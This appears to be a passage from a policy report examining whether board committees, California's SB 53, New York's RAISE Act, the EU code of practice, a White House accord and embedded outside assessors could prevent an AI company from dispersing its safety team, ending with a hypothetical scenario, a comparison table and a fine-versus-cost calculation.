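These reviews could protect a team the way cost estimates protect the Congressional Budget Office. If no model can move forward without a safety case, the people who want to launch it need somebody to write one. But OpenAI chooses the writer, and it could pick the researchers who built the model or a small office that fills in a template. The chief executive could also drop the requirement, since no outsider can enforce a company's internal procedure unless the company has put it into a document that the law covers.

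### California and New York enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 requires such a document. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company chooses those practices. It can also change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per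 violation.

A law that enforces companies' own written commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, assigns responsibility to two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited. Reorganising the staff would not affect either entity. The framework mentions the head of preparedness only in a list of people who may propose changes to it, so OpenAI could leave that post empty without obviously breaking the framework.

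Not For Private Gain calls this document a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the new one says it "may" seek their input. OpenAI says the new framework covers what the law requires and the older one covers practices that go further. This division is sensible, but it leaves the more demanding promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

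SB 53 does protect some of the work. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A company needs people to write these summaries, so it can't easily get rid of everyone who understands the subject. But a handful of people could write them, and the law does not require developers to report how many staff did the testing.

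The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that kept advertising a 30-person safety team after dispersing it could be breaking this rule. Describing safety as a responsibility shared across the company would carry much less legal risk, because that claim is hard to prove false.

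Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law extends whistleblower protections. These cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Closing a safety team does not in itself break the act or pose such a danger. Staff who move from safety to product work might also lose these particular protections, though California's general whistleblower law would still cover reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 does not include outside evaluators such as METR among those to whom staff can report, so it gives little help to employees in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

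New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same framework and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state's attorney general can enforce penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens can't sue. Wiley's summary lists no whistleblower protection, so staff in New York would probably have to rely on the state's general labour law.

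New York's law may be more useful for safety teams than California's because it creates an office that can write further reporting rules. That office might be able to make companies publish how many people work on catastrophic risk and whom they report to. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) asks whether disclosure rules are an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. A simpler problem for safety teams is that neither law requires companies to disclose the team's size.

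### Europe asks about people and money

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter commits companies to say who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level, from the board down to operational teams, and to give those people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A promise of computing power that a regulator could check might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which spent months asking for chips.

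The code also presumes that a company has assigned responsibility properly if it meets several conditions, including that the executive who supports and monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026, which seems to fit that condition poorly. But meeting these conditions is only one way to comply, and OpenAI may have given the formal role to another executive.

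The European Commission enforces the AI Act and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it would have difficulty proving that a company's safety resources were too small. A company that cut its team from 30 people to 10 could answer, perhaps correctly, that AI systems now ran most of the tests.

### A pledge to have a team

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 produced the only commitment that plainly calls for a team. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) promised to adopt internal controls, give the staff who oversee models enough power, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review their progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) but announced no way to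 enforce it.

In early December, the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They are also to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

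The published terms set no minimum size, budget or duration for the internal team, and don't specify whom it should report to. A company that formed a team in December and disbanded it in February would have met its deadline. OpenAI could probably meet the terms with its existing Safety Systems organisation, without hiring anyone.

The accord may still have some legal force in California. If a company announced that it had formed its monitoring team when it had not, it might be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 can penalise. No court has tested this argument, and it would fail if the company had formed a small but real team, because the announcement would then be true.

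### Assessors in the office

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can make the team remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

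An early test of these terms came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence shows. Redaction should be less of a problem if a safety team closes, because Anthropic would find it hard to justify redacting the team's headcount, which would not help another company build a better model.

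On 16 November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for settling disputes, publishing results and talking to employees. The four organisations are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so an assessor who saw OpenAI dissolve a safety team might find that staffing was outside the agreed scope.

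Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison makes METR sound more powerful than it is, since bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't remove them. But even without authority over Anthropic, METR could tell the public that a team has gone, as long as it had access and the right to publish. Anthropic could withdraw the access, though doing so just after closing a safety team would attract a lot of attention.

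Outside assessors also can't fully replace an internal team, because they need insiders who know where the evidence is and can explain it, as Tomek Korbak did for METR at OpenAI.

### Thirty people, next week

Suppose a Californian AI company is subject to every tool described above, including a board committee like OpenAI's and a trust like Anthropic's. On 7 December 2026, its chief executive decides to disperse the 30-person safety team on 14 December. Everyone on the team keeps a job but moves to a research or product team.

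| Tool | Could it prevent the dispersal? | Could it delay it? | What might it reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Yes, if it hears in time and its approval right covers staffing | Yes, on the same conditions | Possibly nothing in public |
| Trust that elects directors | No | No | Nothing |
| Responsible scaling officer | Only by persuading the chief executive or the board | Perhaps for a few days | A warning to the board |
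| Release reviews | No | No, but the next launch might have to wait | Missing expertise, to the people running the review |
| SB 53 | No | No | A revised framework by 13 January, if the old one named the team |
| RAISE Act | No, because it is not yet in force | No | Later changes to the framework |
| EU code | No | No | Staffing levels, if the Commission asks |
| White House accord | No | No | Whether the company says it has a team on 31 December |
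| Embedded assessors | No | No | The dispersal, in a later report, if it is within their scope |

Only the board committee could reliably stop the company from moving its safety staff, and it would have to find out within a week. Under OpenAI's terms, the committee's chair can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives whatever that board receives. But if the chief executive can reorganise staff without telling the board, the chair may learn of the move from the news. Senior executives must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, though the next meeting could be nearly three months after the staff have moved.

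The state fines are too small to change the decision. If each of the 30 people costs the company $1 million a year, an invented figure, the team costs $30 million a year. California's maximum penalty for one violation would fund the team for about 12 days, and New York's $3 million would fund it for about 37. A European fine could matter much more. For a company with a yearly turnover of $30 billion, a 3% fine is $900 million, enough to fund the team for 30 years. But the chief executive could reasonably expect to avoid that fine by arguing that the remaining resources were adequate.

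An even safer plan for the company would be to move 25 people and leave five under the old name. It would then still have an internal team for the White House, a framework that needed no revision, and staff to write the reports that California requires. This would clearly strain only one rule, the EU's requirement for suitable resources. The assessors would probably notice too, since 25 of the people they dealt with would have new jobs.

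Under existing law, a company could bind itself to keep its safety team by writing into its SB 53 framework that the team will have at least 25 people, its own budget and a head who reports to the board committee. It would then have to comply or publish a change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. Because the company could still make the change first and explain it afterwards, the framework would also need to require the committee's approval beforehand. OpenAI's framework already sends material changes to its Safety and Security Committee for "oversight", but with no mention of approval.
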